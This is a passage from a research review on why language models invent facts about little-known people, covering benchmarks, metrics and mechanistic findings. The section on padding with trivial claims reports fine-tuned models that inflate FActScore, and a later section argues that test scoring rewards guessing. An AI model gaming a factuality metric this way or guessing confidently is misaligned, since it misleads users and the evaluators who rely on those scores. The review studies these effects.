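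or zero if no claim is supported. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models produced, which was 26 for biographies. With this target, a biography with 7 supported claims out of 8 scores 41%, and one with 28 out of 40 scores 82%, although its precision is lower. Over 50 biographies per model, GPT-4o averaged 56.7%, Claude 3 Opus 52.7% and the very small Gemma 2B 4.6%.

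The target depends on the other models in the comparison, so adding a few that write long answers lowers the recall of the rest. Its definition has also changed in later use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims, and it uses GPT-5 to run the checks. A more serious drawback for obscure people is that the target can exceed the number of facts on record. If there are only ten, a biography that gives all ten without a mistake has a recall of 10/26 and scores 56%. Part of any fame gradient in VeriScore may therefore reflect how little there is to write about obscure people.

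Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the target from documents about the person instead. They retrieve documents, have a language model extract a list of facts, and merge duplicates. Another prompt asks for two ratings of each fact from 1 to 5, for its relevance to the request and its importance to the subject. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and combined into a weight $w_k$. If $c_k$ is 1 for a fact that the biography covers and 0 for one that it omits, the weighted recall is

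$$\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a list contains one fact of weight 2 and four of weight 0.5. A biography that includes only the weight-2 fact has an ordinary recall of 20% but a weighted recall of 50%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on the 183 people from the 2023 study. With all facts weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall, at 10.9%, and Qwen2.5 7B the lowest, at 3.0%. The lists averaged 11.4 facts, so even Gemini covered little more than one listed fact per person. The models did better on the few most important facts than on the full list. Jafari and colleagues did not publish results by popularity band.

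These percentages are an unreliable measure of what the models leave out, because the extraction prompt asks for specific, unusual facts and discourages general statements. A biography may contain the standard information and still miss most of the extracted facts. Precision was also low, at 13.3% for GPT-4o mini. Zhao and colleagues had found more than 90% for the larger GPT-4o on the same people, and the difference between the two models is far too small to explain that gap. Jafari and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the retrieved documents confirmed it, and those documents yielded only 11 facts per person, while a typical biography contained about 28 to 38 claims.

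### Padding with trivial claims

A model can also raise its precision by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the French footballer Adil Rami. A biography can state that he is a professional footballer, that he belongs to a football squad and that he plays in a football league, which are three correct claims that together contain one piece of information.

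To measure how trivial and repeated claims affect scores, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies containing such claims. One version produced trivial claims and another repeated easy ones. They then scored the biographies with and without a filter called CORE, which discards any claim that follows from another claim it has kept. The filter also gives little or no weight to claims that are true of nearly anyone in a biography, such as that the subject exists or is a person.

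| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, trivial claims | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without the filter, trivial claims let GPT-2 score 28 points higher than Mistral's normal biographies. With it, GPT-2's score fell almost to zero, while the normal biographies lost only 4.4 points. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model needs some information about a person before it can repeat anything true. Trivial claims need no such information, so a model could use them to score well even on people it has learned nothing about.

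## Rates for newer models and for people outside Wikipedia

Newer models make fewer errors about people than the systems of 2023 did, but it is much less clear how far the gap in accuracy between famous and little-known people has closed. Researchers have tested the newer models on different subjects, with different scoring rules and mostly with automatic checkers, so few of their figures can be compared with the 80% and 16% that human annotators found for ChatGPT.

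Some indirect evidence comes from the same 183 people. In the 2025 experiments on response length, Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that 90.5% of GPT-4o's claims about them were correct when they asked for 500 words. Each of the five popularity bands contains about a fifth of the people. If precision in the lowest band were still 16%, perfect scores in the other four would produce an average of only 83.2%. An average of 90.5% therefore requires a precision in the lowest band of at least

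$$5\times 90.5-4\times 100=52.5\%$$

So GPT-4o's precision seems to fall less steeply than ChatGPT's did, provided that GPT-4o wrote about nearly everyone. If it had written about only ten of the roughly 37 people in the lowest band, the average could be 90.5% even if every claim about those ten were wrong. The checker's use of web search may also have raised the average.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 90 entries from Chinese Wikipedia, not all of them about people, divided evenly among three levels of popularity with cutoffs at 1,000 and 100,000 page views a month. They used the levels only to balance the sample and pooled the results to see which kinds of detail models get wrong, so they did not measure the gap directly. Numbers and dates had especially high error rates, both in this sample and in English biographies from HALoGEN, a 2025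 collection of model outputs.

### Subjects that users ask about

Unlike the 2023 sample, *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) drew its subjects from what users ask about, using a collection of one million conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers used language models to help extract names, then removed those with several meanings or no usable web pages. About 7,900 people, places, products and other subjects remained, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page.

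The researchers asked 15 models, all now superseded, for a paragraph about each subject. An automatic checker that followed the FActScore procedure compared the claims with pages from the first ten Google results. The table gives percentages for seven of the models. The response rates are for all subjects combined.

| Model | Precision on people | Precision on all subjects | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
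| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4 | 93.4 | 72.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9 | 92.1 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.5 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.1 | 88.8 | 96.9 |
| Sonar-Large (searches the web) | 78.4 | 85.2 | 97.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.9 | 75.1 | 99.1 |

Most models did worse on people than on other subjects. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was an exception, and its lead over GPT-4o came mainly from its score on people. It also declined more than a quarter of all requests, so its score may leave out the people it had the least information about. Sonar-Large, a successor to the PerplexityAI system of 2023, combines Llama 3 70B with a search engine. It still scored three points lower on people than Llama 3 70B did alone. Sonar-Large wrote about more of the subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

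GPT-3.5, a successor to the 2023 ChatGPT, was an estimated 80.1% accurate on people whom users really ask about. This is not evidence of an improvement over ChatGPT's 58.3%, because the people, the knowledge source and the checker all differ.

To measure rarity, the researchers computed the perplexity of each name, which expresses how unexpected it is to a language model. If Llama 3 8B assigns the $n$ tokens of a name the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the perplexity is

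$$(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is a questionable measure of a person's fame because it also depends on how common the name is. An obscure person with a common first name and surname can have a lower perplexity than a well-known person with an unusual name.

On this measure, models without search did considerably worse on rarer subjects, whatever their size. Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, fell the most. Models with search were less affected. In a separate comparison, all eight models tested, including two that could search the web, did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 dropped the most.

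Both comparisons cover all kinds of subjects and use a strict score, which is 1 if every claim about a subject is correct and 0 if any claim is wrong or the model declines to answer. A small drop in precision can cause a large drop in this score. GPT-4o, for example, made about 27 claims per response. If errors were independent, a model with 99% precision would get all 27 claims right in 76% of its responses, while one with 97% precision would do so in only 44%.

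The strict score also counts a refusal as an error. Claude 3 Opus declined about 16% of requests, so its large drop in score may partly reflect refusals on rare subjects. This is less likely for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which declined fewer than 5%. Their results are better evidence that models still hallucinated more about subjects outside Wikipedia in 2024, though they don't include a separate rate for people.

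### Random entries from Wikidata

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, including several leading ones from 2025. It drew subjects at random from Wikidata, which then had about 118 million entries, far more than English Wikipedia has articles. However, the checking procedure needed a Wikipedia description of each subject, so it did not cover people absent from Wikipedia. The sampling also favoured less common types of entry, such as paintings, over people.

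For each subject, the researchers asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, for example, these could be his occupation, place of birth and children. The prompt gave a person's years of birth and death to distinguish people with the same name, and the researchers instructed the model to say so if it did not know the subject well enough. Each model received ten sets of 150 questions.

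A program first checked whether the response and the Wikipedia description were about the same subject. If they were, other programs looked for the three requested details. The table gives percentages for eight of the models. The wrong-subject rate excludes refusals.

| Model | Declined | Wrong subject | Requested details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 24.4 |
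| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 14.2 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9 | 10.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7 | 7.7 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5 | 60.2 | 51.7 |

The large models usually recognised the subject but still got about a quarter of the requested details wrong or left them out. The two small models at the bottom, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, often described something else. Each wrote about the right subject for 38.8% of all questions. Llama often declined to answer and wrote about the wrong subject in 30% of cases, while Gemma seldom declined and wrote about the wrong subject in 59%.

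Both error rates differ from a hallucination rate in the FActScore sense. The last column counts omissions as errors and covers only the three requested details, so an invented prize in a biography would not count as an error unless the prompt had asked about prizes.

Low wrong-subject rates are also uncertain. In a validation test, nine students judged whether responses and descriptions matched. The program agreed with them 78% of the time and rejected about 5% of the responses that the students judged to be about the right subject. A model that never confused two subjects might therefore still have a wrong-subject rate of around 5%, which is not far below GPT-5's 8.2%.

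Popularity enters the benchmark only as part of an adjustment for difficulty. The researchers combined seven statistics, including page views from 2017 to 2025, the length of the Wikipedia page and the number of links to other entries, and added a weight for the type of subject. If $P$ is the resulting popularity, scaled from 0 to 1, and $Q$ measures how hard the requested details usually are, the difficulty of a question is

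$$D=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(Q-P)}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply difficulty changes. More popular subjects therefore count as easier. To test the formula, Robertson and colleagues collected answers from 34 models and kept 30% of them aside for validation. The rank correlation between difficulty and score was −0.40, where −1 would mean that every question with a higher difficulty rating received a lower score.

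Models thus tended to score lower on the questions the formula rated as harder, but the correlation does not separate the effect of fame from that of the type of subject or the choice of details. It also pools 34 models, some with as few as a billion weights, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5. The scoring may also hide part of any effect of fame, because a refusal earned one point out of three, and a model that declined to describe obscure subjects therefore scored better on them than one that guessed wrongly.

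### A researcher checks his own biography

All the rates so far come from automatic checkers with incomplete sources. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, avoided both problems by asking models for "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checking the answers himself. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) lists the number of incorrect facts for each of 33 models, queried between April 2025 and February 2026.

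| Incorrect facts | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 1B |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Grok 3, o1-mini, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Molmo 2 8B |
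| 7 | GPT-4, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B |
| 8 | Kimi K2 |
| 9 | Grok 4 |
| 10 or more | gpt-oss-20b |

Thirteen models made no errors, which suggests that a model can now write about a person of modest fame without inventing anything. But newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors, but GPT-5.1 made two. Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

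The errors were mostly plausible variations on the facts. Monperrus completed his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 in 2008 with a thesis on model-driven software engineering. Various models gave the year as 2007 or 2009, the university as Lille or Bordeaux, and the topic as debugging, genetic algorithms or aspect-oriented programming. Gemini 3 Pro placed his postdoc at McGill instead of TU Darmstadt. Five models made up five different research groups, all with convincing acronyms such as SWIT or AI4SE.

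Grok 3, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-20b all produced the false claim that Monperrus had won a grant from the European Research Council, and three other models gave the same wrong year for his doctorate. Asking a second model is therefore a poor way to confirm a biographical claim, because both may produce the same error.

The zeros are hard to interpret because Monperrus counted errors but not claims. The longest answer, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was about eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none. Six of the 13 error-free answers contained the words "I don't have", so some models may have avoided errors by saying little. Grok 4's answer also contained the phrase but was not error-free. Qwen3 235B replied that no widely recognised person of that name existed and gave no biography. Monperrus discusses this answer separately, but the list of 33 models does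 not include Qwen3 235B.

Even a detailed biography without errors is weak evidence about a model's underlying error rate. If all 30 independent claims in a biography are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit for the error rate is still about 10%. Monperrus queried each model only once, about one person, so a different wording or a different subject could change the ranking considerably. The paper also has small inconsistencies, since the abstract mentions 29 models instead of 33, and GPT-4's error count is eight in the text but seven in the table.

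Monperrus considers himself representative of ordinary people because he is not widely known. He is probably less representative than he thinks, since a professor has far more public text to his name than most people do, including publications, software and university pages. The paper gives no page views or mentions for him, so he cannot be placed in one of the 2023 popularity bands. His name is also unusual, and he knows of nobody else who shares it, which rules out the confusion between namesakes that affects many little-known people.

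He also tested whether language models could count the errors. He gave each model a biography and a list of all the false statements he had found across the models, and asked which ones the biography contained. Gemini 3 Pro achieved an F1 score of 0.93, even though it had made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.29. This task is much easier than ordinary fact-checking because the false statements have already been identified.

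### Computer scientists and the cost of human labels

In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of biographies of people with modest fame. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 524 computer scientists and compared each biography with a list of facts about the person that other researchers had collected in 2023. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro itself judge five times whether the biography was consistent with each fact, and took the majority verdict.

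In one biography, Richard Hamming, the inventor of an error-correcting code, joined Bell Labs in 1945. The list of known facts gave 1946, so the biography and that fact counted as an inconsistent pair. FActScore checks the claims in the biography, but this procedure starts from the listed facts, so it would miss an invented award unless one of those facts contradicted it. The share of consistent pairs is therefore not a precision and cannot be compared with a FActScore, even for the same people.

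Cowen-Breen and colleagues used the biographies to test a statistical method, which may be more useful here than the biographies themselves. None of the studies by Qiu, Zhao and Goyal, Robertson, or Monperrus provides a human-checked rate by popularity band for a 2026 model. At the 2023 price of $4 per biography, labelling one model's biographies of 183 people would cost an affordable $730 or so, but precise rates for each band would require biographies of many more people.

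Their method reduces the number of human labels by combining them with cheap automatic ones. Suppose humans label $n$ randomly chosen claims, and an automatic checker labels those as well as $N$ others. Let $h_j$ be the human verdict on claim $j$ and $c_j$ the checker's verdict, each 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, and let $\tilde c_j$ be the checker's verdict on a claim that no human has seen. In its simplest form, the estimate of precision is

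$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-\lambda c_j)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda\tilde c_j$$

With $\lambda=1$, the first term corrects the checker's average error. If the checker accepts 38% of claims about little-known people, both overall and in the human-checked sample, but humans accept only 16% of the claims in that sample, the formula subtracts 22 points and gives 16%. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the checker's influence when its verdicts are unreliable. Cowen-Breen and colleagues extend the method to several checkers with different prices and calculate how to divide a fixed budget among them.

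How far an automatic checker can reduce the number of human labels needed depends on how closely its verdicts correlate with human ones. For the combined Inst-LLaMA checker of 2023, the error rates derived earlier imply a squared correlation of only about 0.14 when true precision is 16%, so even unlimited automatic labels would reduce the number by about 14%. ChatGPT with retrieved passages would reduce it by about a quarter. The correction for a checker's errors has to be estimated separately for each popularity band, because the average error changes with the share of false claims.

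### Invented memories in an autobiography

Private events are the extreme case of little-known facts, since they may never have appeared in any public text. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Heather Renze (2026), an early employee of the note-taking app company Evernote, examined a book of 366 daily entries about her life. OpenAI models wrote the entries in the first person in mid-2025, and each entry contained an anecdote and a lesson.

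The documented prompt included a template, two sample entries with personal facts, and a quotation for the day, but not Renze's memoirs or other writings. A language model later compared the main scene of each entry with two memoirs, her published writing, transcripts of her talks and other records. Renze herself settled four disputed points.

| Verdict on the main scene | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
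| Records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real setting or person, but unsupported scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| No connection to the records | 108 | 29.5% |
| Records contradict the scene | 19 | 5.2% |

Records failed to confirm 96.7% of the scenes, but that is not a hallucination rate, because a scene can be true without appearing in any memoir, and an unconfirmed scene may contain several correct statements. Only 5.2% were demonstrably false. These included children who do not exist and a car accident in adulthood that had actually happened in her teens. The prompt also required an anecdote every day from models that had almost no information about her, so they could hardly avoid inventing one.

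A language model assigned the labels, and two other automatic raters each reviewed 60 entries. They agreed with the original in 95% and 98% of cases on whether the records confirmed the scene, but much less often on the finer categories. For example, one entry mentioned 80-hour weeks at Evernote, and the raters disagreed about whether her real job there was enough to count as a real setting. Language models can agree and still be wrong, and Renze leaves a blind check by a human for future work.

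She then repeated the experiment with two newer models on 60 of the days. The raters could not confirm any scene from either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5. When she gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her records and told it to use only supported material, the raters confirmed 10 of its 60 scenes. The raters saw only excerpts from her records retrieved for each entry, so they may have missed evidence for some of the other 50.

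The 12 confirmed scenes in the original book were almost all about her public career or stories she had told publicly for years, such as joining Evernote as its eighth employee. This fits the pattern in biographies, where models are most accurate on facts that appear often in public text. But the sample entries contained personal facts, and nobody recorded what else those conversations contained, so some of the confirmed details may have come from the prompt.

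## Why models invent more about little-known people

A language model makes false claims about an obscure person when training has left it without the facts and it writes something in their place. The missing facts alone don't explain the false claims, because the model could still answer accurately that it has no information about the person.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

Each passage in the training text changes a model's weights slightly, so a fact that appears in many passages usually affects them more than one that appears once. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this effect in models whose training text is public. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these would be the documents that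 mention both Dante and Florence.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant training documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. These counts overstate how often the text gives the answer, since only 33% of a hand-checked sample of documents contained enough information to answer the question. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues linked accuracy to popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views.

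How often a fact appears matters more than how famous the person is. When the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. A famous singer's first school may therefore be as hard to recall as an obscure botanist's birthplace. This fits the finding that biographies become less accurate as they move beyond the best-known facts.

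People who could consult the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then trained it again without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, where it was already poor. The test shows that the documents cause the recall, but it doesn't measure how much each additional document contributes.

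Training on more text of the same kind would probably help little, because five large collections of training text, assembled independently, largely agreed on which facts are common and which are rare, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times BLOOM's number, to answer rare questions competitively. GPT-4o's high precision on the 183 people from the 2023 study suggests that estimate was too pessimistic, but the comparison is loose because a model writing a biography, unlike one answering a trivia question, can choose which facts to give.

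### The singleton argument

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate from how often facts appear in the training data. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. A birthday can't be inferred from a name, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess.

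Their best-known example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been fine-tuned, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses the birthdays that appear once to estimate how many the model never saw, without assuming that it forgets the ones it saw once. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of further examples will concern people missing from the sample.

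Suppose a model then gets 1,000 further birthday questions, about 200 of them on people who don't appear in its training data. A base model imitates its training text, in which writers usually state a date, so it gives a date for these people too. A random guess is right once in 365 attempts, so about 199 of the 200 answers are wrong. That makes the error rate 19.9% across all 1,000 questions, even if the model correctly reproduces every date in its training data.

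The formal version calls a question a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. Let $s$ be the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples $N$, and let $W$ be the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns more than a small threshold probability and how often those answers occur in the training text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because the training text usually gives a date. Standard training pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

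With $s$ at 20%, $\delta$ at zero and 100 million training examples, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples it is about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it gives no useful minimum. The popular version of the claim therefore holds only for very large training sets.

It also depends on whether the 20% is a share of people or of birthday mentions. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear ten times each, then 20% of the people are singletons, but $s$ is 20 out of 820, or 2.4%. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. The 2023 study sampled obscure and famous people equally, so the formula can't predict its error rates.

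Several other assumptions limit how well the argument fits biographies:

- Correct answers follow no pattern. This is nearly true of birthdays, but a model can often guess a nationality from a name.
- The training text contains no errors, and each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these conditions fail.
- The model is well calibrated. Fine-tuning can change this, so the result does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot.

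An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". It noted that few article titles appear only once, so the argument does not explain why models invent titles in references.

### Signals of an unfamiliar name

A model could avoid many of these errors if it detected that a name was unfamiliar and declined to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) that some models compute a signal of whether a name is familiar. They studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

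While processing a name, a model represents it as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that approximates such a list as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. They sorted the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs by asking the models about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Across all four categories, one component was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The component for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on an invented film called *20 Angry Men*.

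To find out whether refusals depend on these components, the researchers changed them directly in the smaller Gemma model:

- Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player.
- Removing the component from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.
- Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player about whom it otherwise declined to answer.

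The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The components that the researchers had found in the base model also controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have linked refusal to a signal that already existed.

The signal does not reliably stop a model from guessing. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it was still more likely to answer "yes" than "no". They also looked for a component that could distinguish wrong answers from right ones when the model attempted a question. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73, which means that it ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

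A model can also recognise a name without having facts about the person. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, researchers found that Anthropic's model Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that circuits for known names can override this, sometimes wrongly. Models may make this error more often with people of modest fame, because their names appear in training data often enough to suppress a refusal while most facts about them appear rarely. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names that fell between known and unknown, so their experiments do not test this.

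### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers judge their models largely by tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This scoring rewards guessing. A model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays at random would score about three points on average, compared with none if it declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing hallucinations. They argue that optimising models for such tests encourages guessing, and that adding a few tests for hallucination will not outweigh the other tests.

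They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the probability that an answer is correct is $p$, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A guess has a positive expected score only when $p$, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is one point, and a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −0.99.

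The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from test scores. Measuring this would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Questions about things that do not exist

If a subject does not exist, any information a model gives about it is invented, so a researcher can measure guessing without checking facts. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up more than 60,000 such subjects by recombining parts of real names and terms, such as a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human. They discarded any that appeared in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. The set includes festivals, elections, accidents and medical terms, but no people.

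The hallucination rate is the percentage of responses that did not decline to answer, as judged by a language model. The table gives this rate for invented events, works and places. The figures for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, come from its low reasoning setting and cover only the responses it completed.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
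| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |

gpt-oss-20b nearly always declined to confirm that an invented subject existed, but usually supplied a location when asked where it was. Jung and Gonen attribute such differences to the wording, since "where" presupposes that the subject exists. A request for a biography makes the same presupposition. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the pattern is not universal, because its rates were similar for all four questions.

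Larger models did not always decline more often. Llama 3 70B gave a location for 36.2% of the invented subjects, compared with 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Jung and Gonen also inspected 64 refusals by hand and found that 11 still contained false information about related subjects.

The researchers compared refusal rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject group to see whether these results also hold for obscure real subjects. Refusal rates for invented subjects had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare real subjects, which had at most 15 mentions in the text collection, but only 0.322 with those for common ones. Models thus respond to rare subjects much as they respond to subjects that don't exist. Part of the correlation may arise because some models decline more often in general. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, also declined relatively often on common subjects.

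### Different errors for obscure and famous subjects

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors about well-known subjects arise in the same way as errors about obscure ones. The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 statements based on Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

The researchers then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this greatly changed the probabilities of the possible answers, the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. They called a wrong answer associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace would be an associated error, since his name often appears with that city. An unassociated error would be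 naming a plausible city for a person the model has learned almost nothing about.

The table shows how the answers divided in the lowest and highest of three popularity bands, based on monthly Wikipedia page views.

| Answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the lowest band and 29% in the highest. The exact split depends on the cutoff. Some correct answers must score below the average for correct answers, so some errors labelled unassociated probably drew on learned associations too. The percentages of correct answers are not comparable with FActScores, because LLaMA-3-8B is a small model and had to complete every statement, whereas it could leave facts out of a biography.

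Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers fairly easily, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but reached only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. Using the probability the model assigned to its answer gave an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, for associated ones.

An associated error is harder to detect because the model produces it in almost the same way as a correct answer. In both cases, the name activates a strong internal representation, information flows from it to the end of the sentence, and the model concentrates its probability on a few answers. In an unassociated error, the flow is weak and the probability is spread over many candidates. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals show whether the model is recalling something, but not whether what it recalls is true.

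By their figures, a perfect filter that removed every unassociated error and nothing else would leave 6 answers per 100 questions in the lowest band, 5 of them correct (83%). In the highest band, it would leave 66 answers, 52 of them correct (79%). Most of the difference in accuracy between obscure and famous subjects would disappear, although rounding makes the 83% uncertain by almost ten points in either direction. However, the model would answer only 6% of the questions about the least popular subjects.

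### Confusing one person with another

Frequency could also lead a model to choose a famous person when the correct answer is someone less known. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with pairs of similar scientists. Each of their 2,925 questions named two scientists and gave a description that broadly fitted both, along with a fact that ruled one out. The models had to choose without searching the web.

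Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers scored each scientist's fame by the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia article. All eight model settings made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They should have made more if the models favored famous scientists.

| Model and setting | Errors when the wrong scientist was more famous | Errors otherwise |
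|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

Errors were also rarer when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' results, because a model is more likely to have learned the fact that rules a scientist out if that scientist is famous. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models follow associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field, and that these can outweigh the decisive fact.

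Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. The researchers asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist. In the low-reasoning setting, Claude answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model setting had an error rate above 3.4%.

The test forced a choice between two named people who both have Wikipedia articles. When a model writes a biography of someone it has barely encountered, it may invent details without drawing on facts about anyone else. Hu and colleagues exclude that kind of invention from their conclusions.

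## What prompting changes

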